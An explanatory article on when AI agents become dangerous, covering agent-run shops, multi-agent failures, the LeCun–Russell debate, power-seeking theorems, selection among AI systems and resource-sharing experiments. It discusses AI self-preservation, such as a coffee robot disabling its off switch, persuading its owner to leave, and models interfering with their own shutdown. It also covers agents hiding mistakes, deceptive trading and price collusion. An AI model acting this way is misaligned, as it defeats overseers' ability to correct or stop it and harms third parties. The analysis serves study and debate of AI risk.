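# AI agents with competing goals and social abilities: when they become dangerous and how they differ from tool-like systems

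## Tools, agents and the properties at issue

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own actions, and acts on the world through software or machines. The agents that have drawn most attention since 2023 run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Software around the model lets it search the web, send messages, keep notes and spend money. Tool-like systems, which are older and more familiar, do a bounded task when someone asks and pursue no goal between requests. Examples include a spelling checker and a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one.

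Agents can cause harm that tool-like systems cannot, but how much harm may depend on an agent's situation as well as its design. Its goals may conflict with another agent's, resources may be scarce, and it may be able to persuade people or other agents to help it. Some of these conditions plausibly make an agent more dangerous, and some may keep it in check, so one has to separate them before judging the effect of each.

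### One reply, or a year of supplies

Suppose a coffee delivery is late and a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to the supplier. The chatbot's task ends when it has written the draft. The shopkeeper then reads it, edits it and decides whether to send it, so they can catch an error such as a wrong date before the supplier sees it.

Now suppose the shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the shop supplied for a year. The agent checks the stock, finds that coffee is low, writes to two wholesalers, compares their answers, places an order and notes the delivery date. If the coffee hasn't come by then, it writes much the same complaint as the chatbot did, sends it, and perhaps orders from the other wholesaler in the meantime. The agent complains without being asked to, acting on an instruction that may be months old.

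The second arrangement adds a lasting goal, freedom of action, and memory. These properties depend on each other. An agent without memory would lose track of the coffee it had ordered, and one without freedom of action could only remind the shopkeeper to write.

Shops of this kind exist. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model's standing instruction was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The experimenters gave it a tool for notes, web search, a channel to customers and control over prices, according to a post by the programmer Simon Willison, also titled *Project Vend*. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, has since moved on to larger premises. By April 2026 an agent named Luna was choosing the stock, setting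 the prices and doing the hiring at a San Francisco boutique, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). At a café that Andon Labs also set up, an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reported, but people still do the physical work.

The agents may still be poor shopkeepers. The closest test to the year-long example is a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for twelve months and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with roughly $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that even the top models ended with a small fraction of that.

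The line between tool and agent is also less sharp than the shop makes it look. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace it with four scales, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals a system can break a task into and juggle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at all. They scored two systems that are now historical:

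| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

These scores are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the scales need further work. Even so, the agent scores one step higher than the chatbot on three scales and no higher on the fourth, so a wider range of tasks does not explain the difference between them. A profile describes a deployment rather than a model, because the same model can be tool-like in a chat window and an agent once someone connects it to a bank account and a notebook.

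*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) finds no consensus on what agency and autonomy mean, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, includes the capacity to communicate and coordinate with other systems among the attributes of agentic AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for this capacity. Their account allows for an agent that never interacts with other systems, and leaves open how such interaction would affect it.

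### Risk profile

A system's risk profile is the set of harms it can cause, how likely and severe they are, and how easily people can stop them. The shop's two systems differ on every count. A bad draft does nothing until a person sends it, but a bad order goes out without human action, and the next decision may build on it. The harm can still be trivial. Luna's best-known mistake, reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), left the shop with a surplus that is easy to notice and cheap to fix.

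Three of the four scales affect the profile. More autonomy means less supervision, because requiring a person to approve every step removes the autonomy. Efficacy limits how much damage an agent can do. Goal complexity makes an agent's work harder to check. A person can compare a machine's summary of a document with a human's summary, but there is no reference answer for a year of purchasing. This is partly why some researchers propose keeping AI tool-like.

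In rating efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish physical environments from "mediated" ones, where a system can affect the world only through people who read its output and act on it. ChatGPT-3.5 had no tools, but it scored 2 rather than 0 because its answers could influence what people thought and decided. On this scale, a system with intermediate power in a mediated environment ranks the same as a tightly constrained one in a physical environment. A system that is good at persuasion can therefore affect the world even when its developers have given it no other way to act.

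### Rivals, shortage and social abilities

Goal competition occurs when one agent's success makes another's less likely. Agents can compete in this way without having desires, just as a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without beliefs that resemble a person's, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out. If two shopkeepers each tell an agent to buy the last fifty cases of a popular drink, the agents compete even though their instructions are identical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two agents that each seek a prize only one can win from two teammates that win or lose it together. Only the teammates have the same goal in the sense relevant here.

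Agents can get competing goals from their instructions or from training, particularly reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for outcomes and makes it more likely to repeat what earned the reward. Selection can have the same effect more slowly, if shopkeepers keep the agents that earn the most and drop the rest.

Obedient agents can therefore still clash. Much of AI safety concerns misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. But even if each agent did exactly what its user wished, the two buyers above would still compete for the same fifty cases. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva give a more serious, hypothetical example in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace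 Research Institute. One state's agent attacks computer networks and another state's agent defends them. Each learns that aggression serves its assignment, and without either having to disobey, the two escalate into cyberattacks with real consequences.

An agent's goal can also compete with a person's. An agent told to maximise profit has a goal that competes with that of a customer who is owed a refund. If an agent's task is to run a shop for a year, an owner who decides to close early prevents it from finishing. Staying switched on could then become an instrumental goal, which is a goal an agent pursues because it helps with another goal.

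Scarcity means that a shared resource is too limited for every agent to get what it asks for. It often produces goal competition, but either can occur without the other. Two agents compete if one is told to keep a file and the other to delete it, even though nothing is in short supply. Agents on one team may face a severe shortage and still agree on who should get what.

Social abilities are the abilities to model, persuade, bargain with, deceive and cooperate with people or other agents. An agent can deceive without conversation. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program, trained by reinforcement learning to make a profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders about the state of the market. The same abilities can also be used for good. Hammond and colleagues expect that AI systems could mediate disputes, monitor agreements and search for settlements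 that people have missed. We therefore can't tell from the definition alone whether a socially able agent is more dangerous than a less socially able one.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Rivalry can hurt even agents that make no mistakes. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard illustration at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In a version with shops, two agents buy for two different shops from the same wholesaler, which has limited stock. Each agent can order what its shop needs or hoard. They order only once, at the same time. The numbers are profits in thousands of dollars, with the first agent's listed first.

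| | Second agent orders what it needs | Second agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent orders what it needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent hoards** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent orders modestly, the first earns 5 by hoarding instead of 3. If the second agent hoards, the first earns 1 by hoarding instead of 0. The first agent does better by hoarding in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so does the second. Both hoard and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each. Better reasoning would not change this, because neither agent has reasoned badly. A promise alone would not change it either, because an agent that has promised restraint still earns more by hoarding.

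Repetition can change the answer. Suppose each agent orders modestly until the other hoards, then hoards in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, lasting restraint earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average, while an agent that hoards from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint earns at least as much when *p* is one half or more, and both earn 6 when *p* is exactly one half. Agents that can remember and recognise each other may therefore sustain cooperation that strangers cannot, which is one reason to expect social abilities to help.

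A more contested way out applies when the agents are copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues report that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near-duplicate should cooperate even in a single round, since the duplicate will probably make the same choice. By this reasoning, restraint is the better choice with these payoffs if the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Other theorists reply that one agent's order does not cause the other's, so hoarding still earns more whatever the duplicate does. The dispute matters in practice because many agents run on the same few models.

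### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents are after and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both were supposed to clear the road. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, and the specialised pair failed in 31. The experiment was small and the researchers built the conflict into it, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real traffic. But the experiment shows that training can make each agent more correct by its own standard while making the pair much worse at coordinating.

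Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they would gain by it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, the restaurants appear full and nobody can get a table. They define an outcome as conflict if some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual hoarding qualifies because both agents would be better off with payoffs of 3, 3 than with 1, 1. The lopsided 5, 0 does not qualify, however unfair it looks, because any other outcome would leave the winner worse off.

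Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of people or rules outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices using competitors' prices and other data. Margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations shared a local market, and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets overall. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices up together. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins rather than from any observed agreement between the programs. The software is also far simpler than a language-model agent, which suggests that collusion needs neither conversation nor much intelligence.

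Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better able to achieve.

How bad the results could be is a separate question. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), Grace, Young and Hart examine the claim that such dynamics threaten humanity's survival. They raise two fair objections, neither of which can be answered by arguing from definitions. They know of no case in which the outcome is that bad, and advanced AI might improve the dynamics as easily as worsen them, for example by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead.

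The discussion below starts with an older dispute about where an agent's dangerous goals could come from, and whether they require a drive like those that evolution gave to animals. It then turns to experiments and incidents, most of them from 2025 and 2026, that test the properties more directly. Cases where agents draw on a common resource test the effects of scarcity. Cases where agents have incompatible instructions test goal competition almost in isolation, because the competition comes only from people's orders. Businesses that compete for customers combine rivalry with the chance to bargain, deceive and collude. Studies of persuasion test AI's influence on people, which doesn't require a rival agent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, tests what cooperation adds when many agents work on one task. Cases where agents enforce rules on one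 another test whether social abilities can instead restrain them.

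## The debate over whether danger requires an evolved drive

The best-known argument that AI systems will not seek power over people starts from biology. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). It has five steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
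2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. Intelligence spread because it helped organisms survive and reproduce, and even the simplest nervous systems contain instincts for both.
3. Among our ancestors, who were often violent primates, intelligence also helped individuals to gain rank and leave more offspring. People therefore tend to confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate.
4. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and no urge to dominate.
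5. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it will pursue the goals that people set for it.

Zador and LeCun conclude from other intelligent animals that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the males occasionally fight over females.

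The animals do show that intelligence and dominance can come apart. But in both species the fighting breaks out where individuals compete for something scarce, in this case mates. The cause could be rivalry as much as hormones, and AI agents can have rivals. (Simulated agents have learned aggression when a shared resource ran short, with no biology involved.)

The argument also has a gap between steps 2 and 4. In a later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner pointed out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that a system that never evolved will lack one. Zador and LeCun need the further premise that nothing else could produce the same behaviour. Critics have proposed two other sources: an agent's own planning, and selection among AI systems.

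### Instrumental goals and the coffee robot

The argument from planning predates the essay. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because some means are useful for almost any goal. He expected advanced systems of any design to improve themselves and protect their own existence. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The idea is now called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

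Proponents of the two arguments debated in September 2019, in a Facebook thread under LeCun's link to the essay. A transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, opened by saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would then stop making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, offered a simpler example in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

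In a milder version of the example, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1, the owner will switch the robot off with probability 0.1, and the time and effort of disabling the switch reduce the reward by 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it gets the coffee nine times out of ten, for an expected reward of 0.90. A robot that disables the switch always gets the coffee, so its reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

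In general, an agent gains by disabling interruption whenever the penalty for doing so is less than the chance of interruption multiplied by the value of the task. Russell's claim that any chance of interruption would be enough, "however small", is true if pressing the button carries no penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 and the task is worth 1, the chance of interruption has to exceed one in a hundred.

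Zador argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because they retaliate. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that his claim was about the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people want to avoid.

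The behaviour needs no instinct, as Russell argues, but it does depend on how much reward the robot loses by resisting, as Zador argues. If disabling the switch reduces the robot's reward by 0.20 instead of 0.01, the robot gets 0.80 by resisting and does better to leave the switch alone. The size of the loss depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can change its owner's mind, or get help from other agents, may lose little by resisting.

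### Whether designers can add brakes

LeCun understood the coffee argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where engineers could build a superintelligent machine and would then give it a moronic objective with no safeguards. People could build cars without brakes, he said, but why would they? He had several replies:

- The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
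- Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, and would build in a way to add more when unforeseen behaviour appeared.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources.

The point about delivery holds for a robot with a single task, and it is a good reason to prefer tool-like systems. It applies less well to the shop agent, whose task lasts a year.

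Safeguard terms are easy to test in the coffee example. One option is a fixed penalty for disabling the switch. Another is to set the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry proposes in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (2026). The table is based on the assumption that someone notices the resistance half the time.

| Objective and situation | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
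|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.10, coffee worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.89 |
| Zero reward if noticed | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Zero reward if noticed, shutdown 90% likely | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Both safeguards work in the original situation, which supports LeCun. The fixed penalty fails when the task becomes more valuable. Boudry's rule still works in that case, because the loss grows with the task's value. But it fails when the owner is very likely to switch the robot off, which is when the owner most needs the switch to work. It also gets weaker as the robot gets better at hiding what it has done.

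A safeguard also has to cover the right actions. Suppose the penalty applies only to touching the switch, and the robot can persuade its owner to leave the kitchen, which reduces its reward by 0.02. It then avoids the penalty and receives 0.98. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, objected more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun that nobody should build a coffee robot without giving it a sense of what matters more than coffee. She also called aligning machines with human values an open research challenge.

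Russell thought designers had already given AI systems the wrong objectives, and cited social media systems that maximised clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a capable company had made the mistake with a very powerful system and found out afterwards. LeCun thought it showed that people correct objectives when side effects appear, as they do with laws.

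Both readings fit the facts of the Facebook case, but it doesn't show what would happen if the system could oppose the correction. A robot that maximises coffee will get less coffee if someone changes its objective to tea, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent shutdown. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the argument, worried that a system might one day be able to foil such corrections. LeCun suggested that an equally powerful AI could set the objectives. Bengio replied that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work well.

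There are many examples of badly chosen objectives in simpler systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. He thinks language models are much less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the instruction, but a conversation can't show what an agent would do over a long task if it had something to gain.

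Near the end of the thread, the disagreement had narrowed. LeCun proposed as common ground that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed objective and that people must be able to update it. He still thought there was little risk of accidentally building something both catastrophic and impossible to correct. Bengio suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but did not satisfy Russell. Omohundro expects the drives he describes to appear unless someone counteracts them, so he and LeCun disagree mainly about how hard it is to do that.

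One of LeCun's replies is now outdated. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, he argued, and it then did its task without regard to that objective, so it could not come up with new ways to achieve it. An agent that runs a shop now receives its goal in an instruction after training and works out the steps itself.

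### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee example concerns one robot with one goal. When the thread appeared, Turner was trying to prove a result about goals in general, but he did not finish in time to join in. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state *s* as

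POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state on, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in.

The formula in effect averages how well the agent could do across the goals it might have, so having more options gives it more power. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

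The result about shutdown comes from counting the ways rewards can be assigned to states. In the main example, the agent can settle permanently in any of four states: "off", one in a room on the left, and two in a room on the right. If each state has a different reward, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will head for the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways of shuffling the four rewards, that state is "off" a quarter of the time, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

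Turner and colleagues proved that this holds for at least half the shuffles, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound to three quarters for this example. A Pac-Man player who stays alive can reach thousands of other end states, so immediate death may be best for as few as one in a million goals.

None of this assumes an instinct, so it answers the claim that only evolution could give an agent a reason to stay switched on. The theorems do make other assumptions:

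- The agent's policy is optimal, and it always knows which state it is in.
- The number of states is finite, and the options are similar enough for a shuffle to map one set onto another.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, although designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorems also establish little about rivals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not prove it, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

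Trained neural networks do not meet these conditions, because they rarely behave optimally and may not aim at reward at all. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a general warning against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. The 2022 paper no longer requires optimality and covers decision-makers that people can redirect to many different goals, which brings the theory closer to real systems. Even so, *The Veto Variable* leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as something to avoid.

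Thorstad objects to how people use the theorems. He notes that money helps with most goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, the fact that power is useful does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. He also cites a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may favor keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off some options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with.

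His cleverest objection is a puzzle called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless idle states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. With 97 idle states and the three states in the two rooms, the state with the highest reward is an idle one in 97 per cent of shuffles. By the same counting, most agents would choose to stay idle forever. If that is right, adding idle states would easily remove the danger. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the idle states alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

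I find it hard to see how anyone who reads the theorems as a forecast can get around this puzzle. They work better as a proof that an incentive can exist without an instinct. The puzzle doesn't affect the coffee example, which starts from a known goal instead of counting goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries to preserve the core of the idea with weaker assumptions about an agent's goals and situation, but defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe.

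### Whether real systems have such goals

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, argues that an AI agent can acquire the goal of surviving without anyone giving it that goal. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

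Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts in the same article that intelligence works this way. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start hoarding the world's resources to make sure they can get it. She thinks the single-minded AI in these stories resembles a large corporation, an idea she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang.

Mitchell's example is a good reason to doubt that *every* intelligent agent will protect itself no matter what. People have many goals and would rarely fight over a cup of coffee. The example of the corporation supports her side less clearly, because Russell had used it in 2019 to argue the opposite. No corporation evolved a survival instinct, yet he argued that fossil fuel companies had pursued profit in ways that threatened everyone and had outmanoeuvred attempts to stop them. But the people who run corporations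 did evolve, so the comparison doesn't settle whether danger requires an evolved drive.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque Foundation for Science, objects more fundamentally to the idea that survival could be a mere subgoal. He argues that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, which it must keep repairing and which can fail. Such a system would care about existing first and about its tasks second. A robot of this kind, when given a job, might ask to do it tomorrow because it was at risk of overheating.

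This may well be the right account of caring, but the coffee robot disables its off switch without caring about anything, and its owner still can't turn it off. Mitchell similarly grants that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

In a 2026 essay, Boudry argues that evolved animals have goals that persist across situations, and that people wrongly project such goals onto machines. A chess program picks the moves most likely to win, but it never resists someone who unplugs it just before checkmate, because its goal covers only that game. Designers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and that always remain open to further instructions.

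That describes a well-designed system such as the chess program. But the program also has no representation of its plug and no action that could protect it, so its indifference is little evidence of how an agent that can read its owner's email and edit files would behave. Readers of the Human Progress newsletter asked Boudry about experiments in which language models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. He replied that the behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt, which suggests role-play rather than a stable drive. One reader answered that unstable behaviour is still enough to refute complete indifference, and Boudry conceded "fair enough" before asking whether the model really cared. Prompt sensitivity supports his case against a lasting desire to survive, but it is weaker evidence against the risk, and he himself advises against giving today's agents unrestricted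 access to email and bank accounts.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Zador and LeCun about where selfishness comes from, but in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) he argues from natural selection that AI isn't exempt. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich restate his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring they have, so it can happen without DNA.

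AI systems arguably meet all three conditions. Companies offer many different models, new versions descend from old ones, and successful lines stay on the market while the rest disappear. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, and expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose 1 per cent of the agents in use have a habit of hiding their mistakes, so their owners keep and copy them more often, and this variant spreads 10 per cent faster per round than the others. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After *n* rounds the variant's share is

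1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

The share of agents that hide mistakes rises from 49.5 per cent after 48 rounds to 51.9 per cent after 49, and is over 99 per cent after 100. No agent in the example tries to spread, and no owner wants agents that hide mistakes.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard the conditions as a bare minimum. Evolution in the wild works through many small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and they borrow ideas from competing lines. Above all, people do the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich compare to the domestication of animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders wanted friendly dogs. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) uses control over reproduction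 as the test of domestication, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

The same arithmetic applies to domestication. If owners find and delete one in ten copies of the mistake-hiding variant each round, its relative growth falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it slowly dies out. If they delete less than about 9 per cent, selection still favours the variant, and its copies are hard to find because it hides its mistakes.

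Hendrycks's strongest reply is that companies under competitive pressure may stop selecting AI systems as carefully as breeders select animals. Boudry answers that ruthless competition between companies doesn't make their products ruthless. Airlines compete hard, and flying became safer because passengers want safe flights. States also have no use for an AI that turns on its makers.

A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, but when a shop's agent deceives a supplier or squeezes out a rival, the harm falls on someone other than its owner, who may be pleased with the results. Boudry mentions that breeders selected pit bulls and Rottweilers for aggression towards other animals but not towards their guardians, and that a state might want killer robots that spare the people who made them. His argument gives real grounds to expect agents to be loyal to their owners. I don't think it gives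 much reason to expect them to treat everyone else well, and those are the people who need protection when agents compete.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent systems escaped human control and reproduced on their own, as domestic animals do when they go feral, selection would favour those that were hardest to switch off. Boudry illustrates this with Robotic Park, a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners get to copy themselves. He thinks that self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

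## Agents sharing a scarce resource

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a real experiment, much milder than the imaginary contest in Robotic Park. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train two simulated agents to collect as many apples as they could from the same patch. The agents had no survival instinct, no language and no reward for harming each other, so any harm they did came from the situation.

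### Apples and wolves

In the game Gathering, an agent earns one point per apple, and each apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, then measured how often agents fired after 40 million steps of training. Both factors mattered. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, an agent gained nothing by removing its rival, and the agents did not learn to attack.

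In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Both games can have the pay-offs of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks were less cooperative in Gathering, where they fired more, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted together more.

Larger networks can learn harder skills, which made agents more dangerous in Gathering and less dangerous in Wolfpack. In Gathering, the harder way to profit is attacking, because an agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can pick apples while mostly ignoring the rival. Cooperating is the harder option in Wolfpack, because an agent hunting in a pack has to take its partner into account and a lone hunter doesn't.

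### A lake that five agents can empty

Most agents that share a resource can only choose how much of it to take, and perhaps talk to one another. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model agents in this situation with a simulation named GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

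The sustainable catch from a full lake is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Small excesses are ruinous:

| | Each takes 10 | Each takes 11 | Each takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, month 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stock, month 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Stock, month 3 | 100 | 70 | 40, exhausted |
| Stock, month 4 | 100 | 30, exhausted | – |
| Catch per agent in a year | 120 | 39 | 32 |

If the group takes *e* tons too many every month, the lake is 2*e* tons short of full in the second month, 6*e* in the third and 14*e* in the fourth. Caught fish can't breed, so each month the old shortfall doubles and a new one is added. Five agents who each try to take two extra tons a month end the year with 88 fewer tons each than if they had taken only the sustainable amount. Even completely selfish agents would do better by agreeing to limit their catch, provided they look more than a few months ahead.

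Most of the language models of 2024 failed to sustain the shared resource. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the lake scenario and five times in each of two mathematically equivalent ones, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Many models never reached the end of the year, and some emptied the resource at the first harvest.

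Many of the agents seem to have ruined the lake because they did not work out what their catches would do to it. In separate tests, models that chose a catch without any group discussion picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on these tests also kept the resource alive for longer. Greed is not the obvious explanation, because the instructions did not push the agents towards either greed or cooperation.

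Newer models still have trouble when a resource barely covers the agents' needs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery. Every agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings don't cover that. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 results, but within the new game Rehm changed only how much fish the lake could support. The table gives the results for agents that could talk but not make binding rules, with 40 runs for each lake.

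| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% |
| Just enough | falls to 32.5, averages 35 | 35 | 5.0% |
| Too little | falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% |

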